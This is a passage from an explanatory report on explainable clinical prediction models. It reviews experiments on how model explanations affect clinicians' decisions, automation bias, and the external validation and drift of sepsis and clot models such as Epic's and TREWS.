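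*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues, by contrast, that a model's explanations of itself help people predict what it will do. Both views can be true, because reasons that correlate at 0.3 with the real influences on a model's answers help somewhat in predicting its next answer but are still a poor basis for deciding whether to trust its current one.

These medical tests all used exam questions, and the models are older than those now on sale. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that the deletion test of Afolabi and colleagues covers only multiple-choice questions, not free text or cases that develop over time. Hospital records are harder to test because they contain free text and change over time. They may also hold thousands of entries, and a prediction could depend on a missing test or a billing code that a model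 would be unlikely to mention.

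## Experiments with clinicians who are shown explanations

An accurate explanation of a model can leave a clinician's decisions unchanged or make them worse. To measure an explanation's effect, researchers give clinicians cases with a model's advice, show the explanation only some of the time, and compare the decisions. The most useful experiments include some wrong advice, because one of the main reasons to explain a model is to help clinicians catch its errors.

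### A biased model and its heatmaps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known experiment of this kind in *JAMA* in 2023. Malcom and Smith summarise it for the university in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present.

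According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians first saw two cases without AI, to measure their unaided performance, then six with a model's ratings for the three diagnoses, and then one with the opinion of a fictional colleague. A random half of the clinicians (226) also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. Some of the models were sound, and the researchers had deliberately biased others. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia.

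Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without the heatmap and by 4.4 points with it. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without the heatmap and by 9.1 points with it, so the heatmap recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy. Most of the additional errors were diagnoses of conditions that the patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice heatmaps that pointed at irrelevant parts of the image.

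An explanation chart for a model built on health records names the model's inputs, so a clinician doesn't have to work out that a highlighted bone stands for age. That could make a bias easier to spot. But age does raise the risk of pneumonia, so a chart with "age 84" at the top looks reasonable whether the model gives age the right weight or far too much. A chart showing that asthma lowers the risk would stand out more. The Michigan result applies to these models mainly as a warning that clinicians may not check an explanation even when its fault is meant to be obvious.

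### Insulin doses with and without reasons

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, studied a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. A hospital in Shanghai has used it since December 2022. Eight clinicians each chose doses for 40 cases three times, at least a week apart. They worked first without help, then with the model's dose, and finally with both the dose and a list of reasons for it. The reasons were calculated with a variant of Shapley values that also credits pairs of inputs. He and colleagues compared the clinicians' doses with those of three specialists.

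The average error was 1.14 units of insulin without help, 1.01 with the suggested dose alone and 0.89 with the dose and reasons. Only the overall drop from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that adding reasons improved accuracy beyond the dose alone. Confidence rose more clearly, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49. Clinicians with one to three years' experience became more accurate, while those with more experience gained confidence but little accuracy. All clinicians saw the conditions in the same order, so some of the gain may come from assessing the same patients for the third time.

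He and colleagues then replaced the reasons in ten cases with shuffled ones that made no medical sense. The benefit shrank and for some clinicians reversed, most of all for junior ones, which shows that the doctors took the reasons into account. The benefit score combines accuracy with confidence, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from worse doses and how much from doctors feeling less sure of good ones.

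Three specialists had reviewed the explanation method in several rounds, and the engineers had added penalties that pushed it away from statements the specialists considered wrong, such as that a rise in blood sugar was a reason to lower the dose. The share of reasons that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the penalties changed only the explanations, not the network. If the network did lower the dose for some patients whose blood sugar was rising, the original method might have revealed it, and the corrected one would tend to hide it. The doctors' growing confidence is therefore poor evidence that they understood the network.

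*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians, who used software that displayed the importance of each input and let them explore it. The clinicians' diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate, but their confidence in them rose significantly, and they rated their trust in the software at 5.18 out of 7. The paper presents it as an advantage that clinicians could "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy". A hospital safety committee might see it as a hazard, since a doctor who is more confident but no more accurate has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

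### Sepsis treatment in intensive care

Two experiments from 2023 used versions of the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs, laboratory values and other data, then recommends the one of 25 dose combinations that it estimates gives that group the best chance of survival. Nobody knows the right dose for an individual patient with sepsis, so the experiments could not count correct decisions and instead measured how much the advice changed doctors' decisions.

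Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 cases each. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the inputs that mattered most. Compared with no advice, the AI's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. The explanation made no difference to the shift in the vasopressor dose. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every condition, so they can't have spent much extra time on the explanations. Some said the listed inputs didn't seem physiologically plausible.

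The other experiment was smaller but recorded the doctors' reasoning. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from MIMIC-IV. The researchers chose moments when the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done for similar patients. Each participant treated the first patient without AI, the second with a one-line recommendation, the third with a SHAP chart added, and the fourth with a chart that ranked five alternative treatments.

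Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw a SHAP chart with its recommendation than when they saw the recommendation alone, and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But the chart did not change their decisions, as they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time in every version, compared with 33% when they had not seen the recommendation. The versions always came in the same order, so the higher ratings may partly reflect growing familiarity with the software.

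The recordings show why a simple rate of agreement is not very informative here. Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Twelve adapted its recommendations, for instance by giving the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor, or by waiting a couple of hours to see whether fluid alone would work. One doctor who was unsure how much fluid to give was glad to leave that to the AI once its general plan matched the doctor's own.

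The SHAP chart was also limited to showing which inputs placed a patient in her group, based on a separate set of boosted trees that Sivaraman and colleagues had trained to recognise each of the 750 groups. It did not explain why the AI preferred one treatment for that group, which was what the doctors wanted to know. For example, one participant could not see why a low blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measurement, should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, and rejected the advice.

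### Antidepressants and three kinds of explanation

Antidepressant choices can be roughly checked for correctness. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose drugs for fictional patients. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice, and a clinician's score was the rating of the drug they chose. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made one recommendation in three wrong. In one case, they recommended venlafaxine for a patient whose heart disease made it a poor choice, an error clinicians could catch from the case description.

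The recommendation came alone or with one of three explanations. The first was a placebo, a sentence stating that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The second listed four features of the patient's history. The third gave a prescribing rule in words, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep.

| What the clinician saw | Average score when the advice was right | Average score when the advice was wrong |
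|---|---|---|
| No advice (the same cases for both columns) | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Recommendation only | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| With placebo sentence | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| With four features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| With prescribing rule | 0.390 | 0.327 |

A good explanation would keep the score high in both columns, and the prescribing rule came closest. That is encouraging for explanations written in clinical terms, but each score has a margin of error of 0.04 to 0.05, and the differences between the explanations were not significant. The only significant result was that clinicians made worse choices, by 0.28 standard deviations, with wrong advice and a list of features than with no advice. Wrong advice without an explanation also lowered the score, so the experiment doesn't prove that the list made their choices worse.

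Clinicians averaged 0.356 across all the cases with advice, almost exactly their score without it. They would have scored 0.667 by following every recommendation. Correct advice raised their score a little, and incorrect advice lowered it by about as much.

### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Stated trust is how much clinicians say they trust the model in a questionnaire, and ratings of usefulness are a similar measure. Agreement is how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. Correctness is how often their decisions match a reference, such as a confirmed diagnosis or an expert panel's judgment.

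Doctors who agree with a model more often do not necessarily make better decisions. Suppose a model's yes-or-no advice is right for 80 of 100 patients. A doctor who always follows it makes 80 correct decisions. A doctor who rejects it for 20 patients at random makes about 68, because the advice was right for about 16 of them. A doctor who rejects exactly the 20 wrong recommendations makes 100. The last two doctors agree with the model equally often, so an experiment that recorded only agreement would miss the difference in their accuracy.

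Stated trust is also a poor predictor of agreement with a model's advice. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes an experiment with 223 dermatologists in which stated trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how far they relied on the advice. Nagendran and colleagues found no relation between how useful doctors rated the explanations and how closely they followed the explained advice. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians more familiar with machine learning rated the advice as more useful, but those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, against 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all.

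Presentation alone can raise trust. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested explanations of a cancer risk score on medical students and members of the public. Participants reported better understanding and more trust with a simple text explanation than with a SHAP chart, but the simple explanation had no such advantage when it was also shown as a chart. A vendor could therefore raise trust ratings by rewriting a chart as text, without improving the model or doctors' decisions.

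*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The further gain from the heatmap was not significant.

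Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) give the broadest count in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen studies measured whether explanations affected performance, which improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Explanations raised trust or similar attitudes in four studies, lowered them in three and had no effect in three. Some of the falls in trust were welcome because the advice being explained was wrong. But in three other studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together, so the reason for a good or bad result is often unclear.

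*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. The intensive-care results don't fit the first claim, because explained advice influenced doctors no more than unexplained advice did. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, cites an experiment in which explanations did help clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. Eleven of the 57 studies it covers reported trust that matched how good the AI was.

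Explanations might also help doctors recognize when they are likely to be wrong. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment on diagnosing skin disease by researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia. It compared a prediction alone, similar images, heatmaps and explanations written by a language model. According to DHInsights, the written explanations did not necessarily make physicians more accurate, but their confidence corresponded better to whether they were right. This matters because doctors who know they are unsure can ask for help. The kidney specialists and obstetricians, by contrast, became more confident but no more accurate, so researchers should compare confidence with correctness case by case instead of reporting average confidence.

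### How strongly wrong advice pulls

Automation bias can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

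These radiologists had all the evidence in front of them, and most could read such images correctly without help. The experiment did not test explanations, but it suggests how strong an influence an explanation would have to overcome. The initial run of correct suggestions resembles hospital use, where a good model is right for long stretches and staff get used to it.

The effect is weaker in some other settings. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 experiment, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the software than without it, whether or not its suggestion was correct. The paper calls that increase significant, but its p-value of 0.058 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

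Experience usually offers some protection against wrong AI advice. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts followed wrong advice less often than others, but experts also tended to reject AI advice more overall, which is a disadvantage when the advice is right. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors treating simulated sepsis patients changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe. Doctors whose first dose was far from the group's average were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation, so a hospital could not identify those at risk by looking for unusual prescribers.

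### What the designs leave out

Most of these clinicians worked through cases on a screen without time pressure. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone but not when they had AI advice, because they relied on the advice more. That extra reliance would do harm when the advice is wrong, so experiments without time pressure may understate automation bias. Simulation suites are more like a real ward. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), doctors examined a mannequin and gave their prescriptions to a researcher playing the bedside nurse.

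The experiments with models most like those built on health records are also the smallest, with eight clinicians for insulin, 16 in nephrology and obstetrics, and 24 for sepsis treatment. The insulin study collected hundreds of decisions, but from only eight people. The review by Jackson and colleagues excluded studies this small. Testing the same clinicians under several conditions in a fixed order adds to the uncertainty. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy alone, then with a model's prediction, then with an explanation too. The predictions reduced their errors, but the explanations did not significantly change their reliance on the model or their stated trust in it. Their confidence rose at each stage, though the researchers suggest that some may have felt surer simply because they were doing the task for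 the third time. Assigning each clinician to a single format avoids this problem, as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) did with 101 radiologists, but it takes many more participants.

Of the 45 studies in the review, 29 used images or video and 36 concerned diagnosis. Risk scores built on health records give a different kind of advice. The recommendations for antidepressants and mammograms were right at least two-thirds of the time, whereas most of Vanderbilt's clot alerts would be false. Clinicians who get mostly false alerts may start to ignore them all, the opposite of automation bias. Explanations would have to help them pick out the alerts worth acting on, and experiments in which most of the advice is good can't test whether explanations do this.

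The experiments also don't compare a model that doctors can read with an equally accurate one that they can't. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) comes closest. Ten clinicians compared a Bayesian network, a readable model drawn as a diagram of linked variables, with SHAP and another post hoc method as ways to explain predictions of which Covid-19 patients needed a hospital bed. They rated how understandable and useful the explanations were, so we can't tell from the ratings which version would have led to better decisions.

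Vanderbilt already has a suitable pair of models, a logistic regression and an XGBoost model that predict clots almost equally well. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians to see the regression with its weights, XGBoost with a SHAP chart, or XGBoost alone. For some patients, a faulty input would make the prediction badly wrong. If readable models help doctors catch such mistakes, the regression group should reject more of the wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones. This experiment would directly test the central claim of Rudin and her supporters, and would cost little more than the experiments already done.

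Even that experiment would measure decisions, not patients' health. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomised study with simulated patients, has the same limitation. Only two of the 45 studies in the review took place in real clinical settings. Jackson and colleagues also cite two hospital studies, one of them a randomised trial on preventing clots in children, in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their own judgement and patients' outcomes did not change. The Tennessee trial of VTE-AI will count clots, but it compares an alert with no alert, so it cannot show whether using a model that doctors can read contributed to any improvement.

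## Validation in other hospitals, in later years and in routine use

A prediction model can become less accurate without anyone changing it. The usual reason is dataset shift, meaning that the patients or records no longer resemble those used to develop the model. Researchers test for this by running the model on later patients, patients at other hospitals, or live data in routine use. Some hospitals first run a model silently, with the scores hidden from staff, because staff who see an alert may act on it and change the outcome.

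### Why accuracy falls

Patients differ between hospitals and change over time. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by the news outlet STAT, which found that a sepsis algorithm's predictive value dropped significantly when the Covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients. Covid causes fever, fast breathing and low blood oxygen, as sepsis often does, so these signs probably became less useful for identifying sepsis.

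Record-keeping changes too. US hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes, ICD-10, in October 2015. A model fitted to the old codes could have used almost none of the diagnoses in the new records until someone translated the codes. Codes also differ between countries. In the Taiwanese and American records that Sun and colleagues combined, for example, paracetamol can have one code in the American data and hundreds of billing codes in the Taiwanese claims. Even a small software update, such as one that stored missing heart rates as blanks instead of zeros, would change the risks that the additive pneumonia model calculates for the same patients.

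New treatments change the relationship between a model's inputs and outcomes. If a hospital began giving preventive blood thinners to every patient with a central line, fewer of these patients would have clots, and a model fitted to earlier records would overestimate their risk. A successful alert has the same effect, because when it prevents a clot, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. Refitting the model to the new records would then lower the estimated risk for the patients the alert had protected, which repeats the mistake of the asthma rule.

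Some inputs, such as an order for a blood culture, reflect what clinicians already suspect, so they depend on local ordering habits. Even where such an order predicts sepsis well, the doctor who placed it learns nothing new from it.

### Clot alerts where clots are rarer

The share of correct alerts can fall even if a model separates patients just as well as before. At a threshold of 2%, the Vanderbilt logistic regression flags 69% of admissions that lead to a clot (a sensitivity of 0.69) and 9.6% of the others (a specificity of 0.904). In the later test period, 1.4% of admissions led to a clot. Among 10,000 such admissions, the model would flag 97 of the 140 with a clot and 947 of the 9,860 without one, so about 9% of the alerts would be correct.

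| Clot rate | Clots per 10,000 admissions | Clots caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 207 | 931 | 18% |
| 1.4% | 140 | 97 | 947 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 35 | 955 | 3.5% |

Where clots are rarest, staff would see about 28 false alerts for each correct one, even though the formula and its accuracy on each kind of patient are the same. Such differences in clot rates are realistic. In Ko and colleagues' data, clots followed 3.1% of trauma admissions but only 0.8% of elective ones, so a hospital that mostly does planned surgery would have a clot rate well below Vanderbilt's average.

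The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is rarely exactly true. Whether the predicted risks are still correct depends on why clots are rarer. If fewer patients have central lines, the model predicts lower risks because central lines are among its inputs. If better care prevents more clots, the inputs don't reflect this and the predictions will be too high.

### Epic's first sepsis model

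Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, is a simple model and the best-documented failure in routine use. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, describe it as a penalised logistic regression, the same family as the LASSO and VTE-AI. Epic developed it on pooled data from three unnamed health care organisations. The software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for every patient several times an hour, and Epic suggested alerting staff at a score between 5 and 8.

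By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis prediction model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, reports what they describe as the first independent test of the model. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model had an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of six, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), of which only 12% involved sepsis. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709.

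Even the correct alerts added little, because doctors had given antibiotics in time to all but 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to two choices in the model's development in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He said Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and timed its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic therefore trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Its AUROC could be correct for its own definition of sepsis and still be a poor measure of how well the model finds cases that doctors miss.

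Epic replied that the researchers hadn't accounted for the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model, and that their threshold suited a rapid response team wanting to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it would have missed more cases, and the model already missed two-thirds of them. Changing the threshold also can't raise the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

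The company also denied that the model was secret, since administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs. But it did not publish them, so researchers without access to an Epic system could not examine them. The accuracy documents were on a website for customers. The model, a logistic regression, spread to hundreds of hospitals without public documentation, and it was not robust when outsiders tested it.

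Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list antibiotics among the model's inputs and consider this one likely reason for its poor performance. An administrator who saw antibiotics in the formula could have asked whether a warning would help a doctor who had already prescribed them. But finding that the AUROC at Michigan was 0.63 required testing the model on patients there, because nobody could have worked it out from the weights.

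### Predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis

Kamran and colleagues examined the timing problem using 77,582 stays at the same hospital from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each stay, they looked for the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such a sign came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then scored the model three times, each time counting only predictions made before a different cutoff.

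| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The strong result in the first row includes scores calculated after patients had developed sepsis. In the last row, which covers the period when a warning would be most useful, the model did no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, said in a news release quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that the team suspected some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

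Inputs of that kind probably explain only part of the loss, because less information is also available early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and drug orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a second penalised regression that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third tests, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the fall in Epic's model might therefore be due to the difficulty of early prediction rather than to its use of clinicians' orders.

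The scoring method may also have lowered the last figure. The researchers gave each patient the highest score from the period they were counting. That period could last days for a patient who never needed treatment, but it often ended within hours of admission for a patient with sepsis, which left fewer chances of a high score.

Alerts from a model that ranks patients poorly may still help by prompting staff to act sooner on patients they were already worried about. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. But in a randomised study that Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues published in 2022, patients in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland received antibiotics sooner when the system alerted both clinicians and pharmacists. The pharmacists may account for some of that benefit. Epic told Becker's that other organisations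 had published on the model's positive effect on patients.

### The same model at other hospitals

Other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study led by Patrick Lyons of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It did worst at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of stays, and best at two where sepsis affected 4% to 5%. It also did worse at hospitals with more cancer and other chronic illness. Patients with cancer often have abnormal blood counts and a fast heart rate without infection, which makes sepsis harder to detect.

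*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 independent tests of Epic's models and compared their average AUROC with the company's own figure.

| Epic model | Average in independent tests | Range across tests | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 |
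| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.77 |

Every average is below Epic's figure, though the difference for deterioration is negligible. The deterioration model had an AUROC of 0.80 at Michigan, both in Covid patients and in everyone else, so accuracy doesn't always fall sharply in new settings, even for Epic's models. Some of the lowest results come from unusual groups, such as the 0.51 for readmission, which is from 467 patients getting intravenous antibiotics at home. The averages also combine very different hospitals, so a hospital can't use them to predict its own result.

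### The second version

Epic replaced the regression in 2022 with gradient-boosted trees and had hospitals train the new version on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the old version. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, from the day each system switched to the new model. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the new model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

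| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

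The new version of Epic's sepsis model beat the old one at every site. The old version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But Epic simultaneously changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis used in training and the use of local data, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from replacing a regression with trees. Testing a regression retrained locally on the better definition as well would have helped answer this.

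The last column of the table gives the share of sepsis cases that the researchers excluded because the patient met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. At Michigan, nearly a third of sepsis patients therefore had no reliable score before they became ill, so the model's real coverage is lower than the 60% suggests.

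The choice of patients also inflates the AUROCs. Wong and colleagues counted everyone seen in the emergency department, and half of MetroHealth's patients left within about five hours. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the new version on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, and ran it silently on 198,494 later ones. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and these patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. A hospital that wants alerts on its wards should look at results for admitted patients.

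The model's measured accuracy also depended on the definition of sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the definition common in research), 0.94 under the one Medicare uses to judge hospitals' care, and 0.85 under the one the US Centers for Disease Control uses for surveillance. Of the same encounters, 2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0% met these definitions, respectively. Two hospitals could therefore report different accuracy for the same model on the same patients.

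The new version relies less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues found no loss in AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition when they dropped predictions made after an order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they dropped those made after the first lactate order.

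False alerts remain a problem. Scoring each patient once, by whether the threshold was ever crossed, does not show how many alerts staff would see. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) criticises this method. Wong and colleagues calculated both figures. There were four to eight alerts for each patient who developed sepsis at any point in the stay, and 21 to 35 for each who developed it within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

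Alerts came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* suggests this may be too late. In that survey, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics, which was on average seven hours before the patient met the criteria. Clinicians are probably quicker to suspect sepsis in a survey about it than on a busy ward, but an alert two hours before the patient meets the criteria could still easily reach a doctor who would have wanted it much earlier.

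### TREWS and deaths from sepsis

None of these studies shows whether fewer patients die. The most prominent study of this question evaluated the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed. Roy Adams and colleagues published the results in 2022. HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022) reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals during the two-year study.

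The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis for whom the alert came before any antibiotics. The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjustment for how ill patients were on arrival, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients with confirmed alerts, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that the difference was 4.5 points among patients whom the system also flagged as high-risk, and that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

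Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study measures the benefit of responding quickly to TREWS, not the benefit of having it. Patients were also not randomly assigned to a quick or slow response, and wards that respond quickly may be better in other ways. Suppose that 1,000 patients are on well-staffed wards, where 12% die and staff confirm 80% of alerts in time. Another 1,000 are on understaffed wards, where 20% die and staff confirm 40% in time. Even if confirming an alert had no effect on survival, mortality would be 14.7% among patients whose alerts were confirmed in time and 18% among the rest.

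| | Confirmed in time | Not confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed wards | 800 patients, 96 deaths | 200 patients, 24 deaths |
| Understaffed wards | 400 patients, 80 deaths | 600 patients, 120 deaths |
| **Death rate** | **14.7%** | **18.0%** |

The difference is 3.3 points, as large as the one in the study, although the alerts had no effect. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would not remove it, because in this example they are equally ill on both kinds of ward. The bias could also run the other way. Doctors may confirm alerts fastest for the patients who look worst, and those patients are more likely to die, which would make TREWS seem less helpful than it is.

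The prospective design still improves on tests with old records, because clinicians saw the alerts and acted on them. Early antibiotics plausibly save lives, but the estimate of 3.3 points could be too high or too low, and only a comparison with similar patients who had no alerts could show which. The Tennessee trial of VTE-AI has such a comparison group.

### Drift over the years

Calibration usually worsens before discrimination does. A model can go on ranking patients correctly while its predicted risks become too high or too low, which is called calibration drift. In a study published in 2017, Sharon Davis and colleagues at Vanderbilt fitted seven models for kidney injury to admissions at US veterans' hospitals and tested them on nine later years. All seven ranked patients about as well at the end as at the beginning, but all overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew over time for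 the regressions but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

That result favours the complex models, but the neural network had the worst calibration slope in the later Vanderbilt comparison for clots. No type of model seems reliably immune to drift. How far the predicted risks drift probably depends more on what changes in the hospital, and whether the inputs reflect it, than on the type of model.

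Tests of newer systems are too short to show much drift. Dutta and colleagues checked the AUROC weekly and found no decline, but their data cover less than six months. Emory's part of the four-site study covers two months. A model that a hospital trains on last year's patients ought to do well at first, but its performance in its third year is harder to predict.

### Whether foundation models transfer better

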